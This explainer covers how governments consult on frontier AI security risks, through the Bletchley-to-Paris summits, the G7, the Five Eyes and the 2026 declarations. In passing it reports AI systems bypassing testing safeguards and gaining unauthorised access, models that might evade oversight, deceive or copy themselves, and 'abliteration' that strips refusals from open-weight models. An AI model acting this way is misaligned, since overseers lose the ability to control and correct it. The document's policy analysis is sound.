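# Multinational Consultation on AI Security Risks

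## What do governments consult one another about, and why?

Governments consult one another on the security risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by exchanging information, publishing joint statements and sometimes working together. They mostly discuss cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and technical help for people who want to build weapons of mass destruction. They consult through the G7 group of large democracies, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), a network of government testing bodies, the United Nations, a US–China channel and looser coalitions of willing states. Nearly all of this cooperation rests on political promises. Organised consultation began in November 2023, when the UK convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

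### The basic terms

The talks concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many things, such as writing code and summarising research, while a narrow one does a single job. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under this definition, the set of frontier models changes as AI advances, and a model that alarmed officials in 2023 is ordinary now.

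CBRN stands for "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear," and officials use it for such weapons and for the materials and knowledge used to make them. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and communications.

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains towards a harmful task by using an AI model, compared with other tools such as web search. A model that only repeats information available in any library gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well one group does with the model and another does with only a tool such as the internet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an uplift study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

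Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for this. Political concern has grown since. In September 2026, 22 leaders cited AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, the Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

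An AI evaluation institute is a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Older documents call these bodies AI safety institutes. A non-binding declaration is a joint text that states political intentions without creating legal duties, so a government that ignores one may be embarrassed but won't be taken to court for it.

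### Why one state cannot manage these risks alone

Most countries do not develop the AI models whose risks concern them. Of the notable models that appeared in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. A small number of models underlie applications in health care, finance and education that reach billions of people. A flaw in one model can therefore appear in many countries at once, and the government with legal power over the developer is usually a foreign one. Information is just as unevenly distributed. Developers know what data went into a model and how it performed on internal tests, but they publish only part of this. Governments hold classified intelligence about attackers that developers never see, though a small state may lack both this intelligence and the developers' information.

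This dependence had practical consequences in June 2026, when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using the newest models of Anthropic, a leading US developer. SecurityWeek reported that French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models but criticised the directive as a "strictly nationalist" reaction.

Attackers also operate across borders. A criminal gang can use a model from a company in one country, work from another and shut down a hospital in a third, and the police in each country see only part of the crime. If one country tightens its regulations, a developer can move to a country with looser rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Governments may also hesitate to slow their own industry if they suspect that others will not slow theirs.

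Open-weight models are the hardest case. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its answers, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues describe the benefits: researchers can inspect such a model, people with little money can adapt it to a minority language or a medical clinic, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But a release can't be undone. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which makes the model harder for casual users to get but doesn't remove copies on private disks. A skilled user can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and the developer can't push a repair to every copy, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. When one country allows a release, it in effect decides for all the others. Theft of a closed model's weights would have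 much the same result, though nobody would have chosen to release them.

Some AI problems may not need an international answer. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Peace Forum, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) call global governance costly and slow, and think it impractical for cross-border effects that need a quick response. Bengio and colleagues add that coordination limits national sovereignty and leaves less room for countries to experiment with different rules. Slowness is a particular problem for cyber threats, because a newly found flaw may need repair within days. These objections apply more to slow, sweeping arrangements than to informal ones limited to severe harms.

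Rival governments may also consult one another because they face common threats. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that no leading nation wants criminals or terrorists to turn powerful models against its infrastructure. He adds that China, the United States and the UK each have far more digital territory to defend than any such group. Cooperation could start there even while the countries compete over everything else. The argument is weaker when the attacker works for a state, because a government with its own hackers has reason to withhold some of what it knows. Bengio and colleagues find that state-associated groups already use AI in cyber operations.

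### What "consultation" covers

Consultation covers activities of very different weight. In the lightest, governments compare their assessments of what AI models can do. The *International AI Safety Report* is the most developed example. Leaders at Bletchley asked for it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated experts to the panel that reviews it. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit any government. These limits probably help explain the panel's wide membership. The nominating countries in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States.

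Agreeing on a text is harder, because every government must accept the same words. On 29 May 2026 the G7 digital ministers met in Paris and issued a joint declaration committing themselves to a "comprehensive and responsible approach" to digital technologies (G7, 2026). Such texts often contain phrases this broad. They record that a subject is on the agenda, and officials can cite them later when they ask for money or staff.

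Testing together requires governments to share methods, and sometimes access to unreleased models. An early step was a session on safety testing on the second day at Bletchley, where ten countries and the European Union met with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the outcome, records that participants recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration a day earlier but is not among the governments in this statement. Pairs of countries have also made their own arrangements. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two governments announced that they intend their institutes to collaborate.

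Governments act together when their officials take on a common task. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, the leaders ordered an assessment of what frontier models might do to the financial system, productivity and labour markets, and gave the work to financial authorities and cyber specialists, as News Times reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). This is a modest example, since an assessment protects nobody by itself, but unlike a declaration, it gives named groups work to deliver.

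Treaty negotiations produce law, and governments must usually get the text through a domestic approval procedure before it binds them. The Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention of September 2024 was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The European Commission signed it, but Rice and Lindsey Curtet noted five months later that the EU's participation still depended on a decision of the member states' Council and on the European Parliament's consent. Joining a declaration is easier. New Zealand was not on the original list of countries in the Bletchley Declaration and simply joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The drawback is that a country could withdraw from a declaration just as easily.

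### Four summits, from safety to impact

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and planned to identify risks of shared concern and build common scientific evidence about them. Each country would develop its own policies in response, and the declaration acknowledged that approaches might differ. Its lasting results were the scientific report and the practice of holding further meetings. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called it a "landmark agreement", which is a fair description if judged by who signed it.

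At the Seoul summit of May 2024, eleven governments agreed that their new institutes would share information and research, and sixteen companies promised to assess their frontier models for potential harms, as The Logic reported in *AI safety institutes form network*. Scientists also presented an interim version of the safety report. The resulting network of institutes first met in November 2024, with representatives of nine countries and the EU. The network is arguably the most practically useful result of the summits, because its members are technical staff who can work together between summits.

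France renamed the February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus towards innovation and investment. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the organisers kept almost all discussion of risk out of the programme, so experts presented emerging security threats in nearby hotels. He belongs to the AI safety community, which lost the most from the change, but the public record supports his general account. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I am not here to talk about AI safety".

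The final statement also lacked the unanimous support seen at Bletchley. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) released it with a list of 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The list includes China and India but not the United States, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia or Türkiye, all of which had been at Bletchley. A British spokesperson said the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. The United States and the UK, the two governments with the strongest testing institutes, apparently stayed out for quite different reasons.

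New Delhi hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026. Its theme was how countries outside the small group of AI producers could adopt AI by getting models, computing power and skills. Secure and trusted AI is only one of the New Delhi Declaration's seven pillars, which also include economic growth, science and social empowerment (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Eighty-eight countries and international organisations adopted the declaration, including the United States, China and the UK, and the number later passed 90, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The principles are voluntary, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". Many governments can sign a text that requires little of them, so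 the return of the United States and the UK is weaker evidence of security cooperation than the number of signatories suggests.

### Security returns in 2026

After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals. He wanted separate, narrower channels for safety and security, partly because the United States would find these easier to accept. Events have supported the first half of his advice. Security returned to the top of the agenda in 2026, mostly outside the summit series, at the G7 in Evian and then in the September call for controls on frontier models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched.

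On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about fifty participants in Paris, including heads of government, AI company executives and the US Treasury secretary. The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, repeats the case for consultation, which is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models that would draw on the network of institutes, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies supported the text at its launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Despite the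 narrower focus, the United States did not sign, though its Treasury secretary attended.

Six days later, the United States and nine partners signed a separate declaration in San Francisco, where "security" had a different meaning. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) describes an agreement to protect the technologies, energy supply and logistics needed to develop AI, and to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. The Paris signatories, by contrast, want to protect people from what frontier models can do. Both groups argue that no nation can manage alone. No country originally signed both declarations, although a US official expected the Netherlands to sign the San Francisco one the following week.

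## Who convenes the consultations, and how do they work?

The host government shapes nearly all of these consultations. It sends the invitations, proposes the agenda and usually writes the first draft of any text. Some governments host because they chair an established group. Australia chaired the Five Country Ministerial in 2026, and France held the presidency of the G7, which has no headquarters or permanent staff. A leader can also invite participants outside the established groups, as Macron did in November. The role of companies differed at each meeting. Only the security ministers put their names to the Sydney communiqué, company chiefs had lunch with the G7 leaders at Evian, and in Paris companies signed the final text alongside presidents and prime ministers.

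### Five security ministers in Sydney

The home affairs, interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries, who are responsible for matters such as policing, borders and domestic security, met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. The five countries' cyber agencies work together through separate channels and issue their own warnings. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) lists five priorities: state threats, terrorism and violence, the security of major events, organised crime, and AI and national security.

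AI also comes up under most of the other headings. In the full communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), the ministers say that AI amplifies the activities of hostile states and gives terrorists new tools for propaganda, fundraising and planning attacks. They also blame AI for much of the growth in online scams. In these passages, AI is a tool for people the ministers were already pursuing. The section on AI and national security adds a different subject, the models themselves.

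The ministers discussed which "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model" may call for additional government scrutiny. No government can examine every model, so officials need a rule for choosing which ones to scrutinize. One possible rule is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or scrutiny. A government might set one at the point where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. But "characteristics" is broader than "capabilities" and could also cover open weights or the country where the developer is based. The communiqué doesn't name any characteristics, and "discussed" is a weak verb, so outsiders cannot tell whether the five governments agreed on a list, argued over one or merely compared national positions.

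The ministers also exchanged lessons from their national tabletop exercises on AI, in which officials talk through an invented emergency and decide at each turn what they would do and whom they would call. These exercises are inexpensive and tend to expose serious problems, such as two ministries that each think the other is in charge. The governments have good reason to keep the results private, since a list of such problems would help an attacker. Sharing lessons still falls short of a joint exercise, because five separate national exercises can't test whether an official in Canberra would reach the right person in Washington in the middle of the night.

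In their most concrete promise, the ministers committed to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and stronger cyber security. They addressed this to companies, but the obstacle to access in June was the American ban on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, which the communiqué does not mention.

The ministers issued a single text in the first person plural, so each had to accept every sentence. The British government posted it on 28 August, two days after the meeting. The AI section sets no deadline and names no official or working group to continue the discussion. The text also contains nothing on CBRN weapons, but that doesn't mean the five governments neglect the subject.

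### Company chiefs at the G7 summit in Evian

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. France chaired it in 2026 and held the leaders' summit at Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June. *Évian 2026* (2026), a study by the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, reports that France also involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the preparations and brought in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Ukraine as outreach partners.

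G7 digital ministers had already discussed AI risks at their meeting in Paris on 29 May. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, they stressed the need to stay ahead of cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological capabilities. On AI, they agreed only to hold further discussions to understand one another's frameworks for assessing risk. Most of the meeting dealt with children's online safety, and the ministers agreed on shared principles for that.

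By the time the leaders met, two events had made AI more urgent. Kirton (2026) describes both as shocks in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, written the day before the AI session. One was the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed the leaders how vulnerable their military, government and infrastructure systems were to attack. The other was the American ban on foreign access, a few days before the summit. Kirton, who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, adds that no G7 leader is an expert on AI, which helps explain why they wanted the people who build it to attend.

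The session was a working lunch on 17 June, titled "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption". About a dozen executives attended. According to the Policy Center for the New South, they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI. Smaller firms also attended, including Cohere from Canada, Sarvam AI from India and Sakana AI from Japan. None of the companies the think tank names is Chinese. Kirton counts this as only the second time in the group's 52 years that leaders had met business representatives in a formal summit session. The first was with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, also hosted by France.

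The executives disagreed. Amodei and Hassabis reportedly argued for closer coordination among democratic allies, easier access to the most advanced models for those allies, and tighter controls on exports of sensitive technology to China. Altman favoured a more open, global arrangement built on technical standards and testing. He called for an "international forum", according to WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), while Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together. French and other European representatives also wanted assured access for allies and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Each position suits whoever held it, which is a fair reason for caution about companies' advice on their own regulation, though that advice may still be right.

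The lunch produced little in writing. The summit issued nine joint statements, of which *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) connects one with AI, a declaration on children's safety online that covers chatbots and AI-made images of child abuse. The leaders did order the assessment of frontier models' effects on finance and labour markets, and the Australian outlet iTnews also reported talks on a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models. The Policy Center for the New South concludes that the leaders created no formal institution but set an important precedent. That precedent matters if later hosts follow it, as Macron himself did within five months.

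G7 joint statements need the consent of every member. Each leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, who negotiates the wording with the others before the summit. If any member refuses, the host can instead publish a chair's summary, which gives the host's account of the discussion and commits nobody else. Canada did this in 2025 after Trump left its summit early. European officials expected similar trouble at Evian on the most contentious subjects and were relieved when the summit produced nine joint statements.

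In the autumn, France wanted the G7 to set up a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, told the French Senate that she had sought commitments to the group at ministerial meetings in September and October. The United States would not join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico Europe. An anonymous White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and worried about needless bureaucracy. The objection has some merit, since a group with a loose mandate can take up a lot of officials' time. Other members had similar ambitions to France's, however. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon,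 said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

After the online ministerial meeting of 20 October, France published a summary in its own name as president of the G7. It listed closer coordination in identifying risks, the sharing of incident data and a separate high-level group only as things to consider. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* was more positive, reporting that the G7 had agreed to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods of assessing risk. The two accounts are compatible, because agreeing to consider something commits governments to very little. But anyone who saw only the headline would think that all seven governments had endorsed a joint text.

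The finance ministers have had less difficulty. They met with the G7's central bank governors in Bangkok on 15 October, and the next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group planned to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in view of the growing links between financial services. The plan is probably the closest thing to a direct result of the leaders' order at Evian. According to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), officials had not set a date for the exercises.

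### The Paris Declaration of 9 November

Macron convened the November meeting outside any formal group, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had described it as a gathering of practitioners, researchers and industry figures under the label "Global Tech Thinkers".

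The final guest list was much more senior. Heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK took part, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color. So did Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that works extensively on AI policy. Executives from seven companies, researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and people from civil society also took part. Some participants attended at the Élysée Palace, while others, including the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined remotely.

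The Élysée published the finished text online the same evening under the title *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Officials and companies had presumably settled most of the wording beforehand, since fifty people on a call could hardly have drafted it in an afternoon. The Dutch government published it a day later as the "Paris Declaration", and both titles are in use. The signatories cite the G7 meeting at Evian and the UN Security Council's September session on AI as part of the groundwork. They make three commitments.

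The signatories committed to building a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and tools that keep pace with the models. Their priorities are dangerous misuse, such as in cyber and CBRN, and the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment (when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend), including loss of control. The network of AI evaluation institutes is to help make results comparable across regions. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. It could hold stress test results or protocols for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave.

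Under the commitment on responsibility, all signatories promise to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Including training and internal use is useful because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer has seen it. The phrase "within their control" excludes open-weight models that other people already run.

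In the commitment on warnings, the signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in promptly telling one another about serious cyber incidents and cases where people lose control of an AI system. Governments promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Developers "commit" to disclosure and to shutdown mechanisms. They support testing by independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices and arrangements, so a company that already admits outside testers may not have to change anything. On open-weight models, developers only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. ABC Color reported that policymakers had committed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, but the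 published text also uses weaker wording here, and they only "recognize the need" for laws that would do so. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. Sixteen companies had already made safety promises at the Seoul summit in 2024, but in Paris states and companies signed one text. Because it gives duties to both, a government that complains about a company's conduct can now expect the company to ask about the government's whistleblower channel.

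#### Who signed, and who did not

The Government of the Netherlands lists nine states and nine companies. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The early press list of six states and ten companies, which Stanciuc (2026) also gives in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, includes Sakana AI but not Japan, Sierra Leone or the UK. The Canadian prime minister announced the same states and companies, added four civil society organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri), and noted that the list would keep changing, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Late additions could explain the three extra states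 on the Dutch list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the initial supporters. Some doubt remains about Sierra Leone and the UK, because the nine states on the Dutch list are the same nine whose leaders took part in the meeting, and an official in a hurry could have copied one list into the other. The Dutch list is still the fullest official one.

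The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, although Hassabis and Wang both attended the Evian lunch. Germany and Italy are also missing from the Dutch list, so it includes only four of the G7's seven members. The US absence was consistent with Trump's position at the UN General Assembly in September, where he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

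The American companies that signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have made promises to foreign governments that their own government has declined to make. They can keep many of these without Washington's help, for instance by publishing what they know about a model's risks. But if the US government again bars foreigners from a model, as it did in June, the voluntary text the companies signed will not give British or Japanese testers access to it.

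Critics concentrated on enforcement. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement but that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up. The French communiqué gives neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). These criticisms are correct as far as they go, but some of the promises are at least easy to check. For example, anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists in a year's time.

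No single body is in charge of the follow-up, and governments have described the next steps differently. Burnham offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, backed more technical exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. On 2 December Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his government would work through the G7, the G20 and coalitions on specific subjects. He had raised the matter with Trump, Macron and Burnham, and he conceded that the US administration held a different position. Carney spoke just after intruders, apparently with the help of AI tools, stole information from Canadian government networks. He called the next six months essential, according to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional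 ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026).

### How the formats compare

| | Five Country Ministerial, Sydney | G7 summit, Evian | Paris meeting, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Five fixed members | Seven fixed members and the EU, plus the host's guests | Anyone the host invites; the text is open to new signatories |
| Level | Home affairs, interior and security ministers | Heads of state and government | Heads of state and government, a US cabinet member, company chiefs, researchers |
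| Role of companies | Partners for later work; not parties to the text | Guests at one working lunch | Co-signatories with duties of their own |
| Secrecy | High: the topics are public, the conclusions are not | Medium: private talks, but positions reached the press | Low for the text and the names; the discussion was closed |
| Type of output | One joint communiqué by consensus | Joint statements by consensus, or a chair's text if consensus fails | Non-binding declaration, signed by those who agree |

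A small group whose members have long trusted each other can discuss things that a large one can't. The Five Eyes countries have shared secret intelligence for decades, so their officials have rules and equipment for handling it. A minister can also admit to four colleagues that a national exercise went badly, which no minister would do in front of ninety governments. Drafting is easier too, because fewer governments have to approve each sentence.

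The Five Eyes consultation has limited coverage. Its members include the United States, home of most leading AI developers, but not China, which produces the next largest share of notable models, or France, where Mistral AI is based. A developer in Hangzhou has no reason to take notice of the five ministers' conclusions about dangerous characteristics, and a health ministry in Kenya that relies on the same models will not hear of them. Secrecy also shields the governments from criticism, because parliaments and researchers can't judge a list of characteristics they have never seen, or tell whether the ministers drew one up. The Policy Center for the New South raises a related worry about the G7, which now reaches beyond its members through guests and informal coalitions. This makes the group more responsive, but the host chooses the guests, which is a weak basis for speaking on behalf of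 the world.

Small groups don't always agree either. The G7 has only seven members, and in the autumn one of them blocked a joint text on testing. That country has most of the leading developers, so the other six could not get the same result on their own. Trust between intelligence agencies evidently doesn't extend automatically to commercial AI models, since the American ban in June applied to foreign nationals in general, including those from Five Eyes partners.

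Precise commitments are harder to reach in broad meetings because each additional government can object to them. The New Delhi summit attracted about ninety signatories, but its principles required little of them. Broad meetings still give governments without AI developers a say and can spread a common vocabulary. At Bletchley, China and the United States endorsed the same text.

The Paris format avoids the veto by letting objectors stay away. On 20 October, France failed to get a joint G7 text on testing and incident sharing. Less than three weeks later, it had much of the same substance in a declaration, with support from several of the leading companies but without the American government's signature. A coalition like this works best where its members can act by themselves, for instance by running their own tests and publishing the results, and badly where they need something from an outside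 government, such as permission to use a closed model. This limitation is one reason France has not given up on the G7. Le Hénanff plans to reopen the G7 talks in December, when the United States will again be able to refuse.

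## Which AI risks do governments treat as shared?

In joint texts on frontier models, governments most often name cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control as risks. However, the two major joint texts since 2023 with the most signatories mention none of these.

### How the joint texts name the risks

Four texts belong in the comparison besides the Bletchley Declaration, the Sydney communiqué and the Paris Declaration. At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The AI Action Summit in Paris produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and governments endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. At Evian, G7 leaders addressed frontier models in their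 *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).

In the table, "strong" means the signatories express special concern about a risk or promise to act on it. "Moderate" means they name it with less emphasis or deal with only part of it, and "weak" means they mention it only briefly. All seven texts are non-binding.

| Text | Cyberattack | Critical infrastructure | CBRN weapons | Loss of control | Model theft | Removal of safeguards |
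|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Strong: "especially concerned" | No | Moderate: special concern about biotechnology, but no mention of weapons | Moderate: "issues of control" as a source of substantial risk | No | No |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | No | No | Strong: chemical and biological weapons as a "severe" risk | Strong: evading human oversight as a "severe" risk | No | Weak: robustness of safeguards as one criterion for assessing models |
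| Paris summit, February 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No: only unspecified "security aspects" | No | No | No | No | No |
| G7 at Evian, June 2026 | Moderate: a request to cyber experts to share more information | Weak: the financial system only | No | No | No | No |
| Sydney, August 2026 | Moderate: hostile states' cyber activity, amplified by AI | Moderate: as a target of hostile states | No | No | No | No |
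| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Strong: a "particular focus" of joint testing | No | Strong: the same focus | Strong: the same focus | No | Moderate: developers "acknowledge" the risk |

Only the first and last texts cover all three of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The United States and China both joined the first, but neither signed the last.

A risk's absence from a public statement is weak evidence about what officials discuss in private. Negotiators may leave a risk out because another group already handles it, or because one government objects. The G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto reports that leaders and company chiefs at Evian discussed threats of cyberterrorism and threats to national security. Their statement on growth mentions neither.

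### Cyberattacks and weapons

Cyberattack appears in four of the seven texts, more than any other risk. Surprisingly, the Seoul ministers left it out when they tried to define "severe" risks, choosing weapons and models that escape oversight. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that AI would soon make attacks faster, cheaper and more damaging, and said the threat was "months away, not years", as reported in The Daily Aus' *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI*.

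The wording on weapons has become more precise. At Bletchley, governments wrote only of "biotechnology", which covers vaccine research as well as biological weapons. In Seoul, ministers described a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. "Meaningfully" presumably excludes a model that only repeats a textbook. "Non-state actors" leaves out governments' own weapons programmes, which makes the sentence easier for any government to sign. The ministers could also refer to existing law, including the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. Radiological and nuclear weapons first appeared in the joint texts in the Paris Declaration, as part of the abbreviation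 CBRN, and its signatories didn't describe any scenario involving them.

Critical infrastructure appears in these texts less often than its prominence in speeches would suggest. The Sydney ministers listed it under state threats, as something hostile governments target with many tools. The Paris signatories wrote of "cascading systemic risks" instead. They may have thought "cyber" covered infrastructure, since a power grid is a target rather than a kind of misuse. But naming infrastructure makes it easier for the operators of hospitals and banks to argue that they should take part in the consultations.

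### Autonomous agents, removed safeguards and stolen models

At Bletchley, governments worried about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a concern that is hard to turn into a test. Six months later, ministers in Seoul more concretely described models that might evade oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. They also asked for more data on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

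In the Paris Declaration, governments and companies treated control as something that could already go wrong, listing "AI control incidents" beside cyber incidents. Concern about control extends well beyond the nine states that signed in Paris. The leaders who called in September for controls on frontier models wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the endorsers included leaders and senior officials from Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is on the Dutch list of Paris signatories.

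The newest item is the removal of safeguards by users. By "safeguard circumvention", the Seoul ministers meant a model getting around its own controls. The Paris signatories were concerned about people who strip the controls out of a model they have downloaded. Close monitoring of a model helps with the first problem but not the second, which depends on what developers release. The same sentence also mentions the need to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, probably because of signatories such as Hugging Face, which hosts them.

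No text in the table mentions the theft of a model's weights. The G7 leaders promised to address "technology leakage" from strategic sectors, but in a passage on supply chains and unfair trade practices. Some domestic laws go further, such as California's, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of weights. One likely reason joint texts omit it is that the obvious suspects include other states' intelligence services, whose governments attend some of the same meetings.

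### Bias, jobs, power and war

Some governments think the list of extreme risks is too short. At Bletchley, governments called fairness, bias, privacy and data protection "critically important", but discussed them separately from frontier models. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave wider risks more attention. Its participants wanted to avoid market concentration, agreed on a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and welcomed another, with the International Energy Agency, on AI's energy use. The only specific risk they named under trust and safety was to "information integrity", meaning whether people can rely on what they read and see. By November 2026, bias, jobs and energy were no longer in the Paris Declaration, though the G7 leaders had kept labour markets on their own agenda in June.

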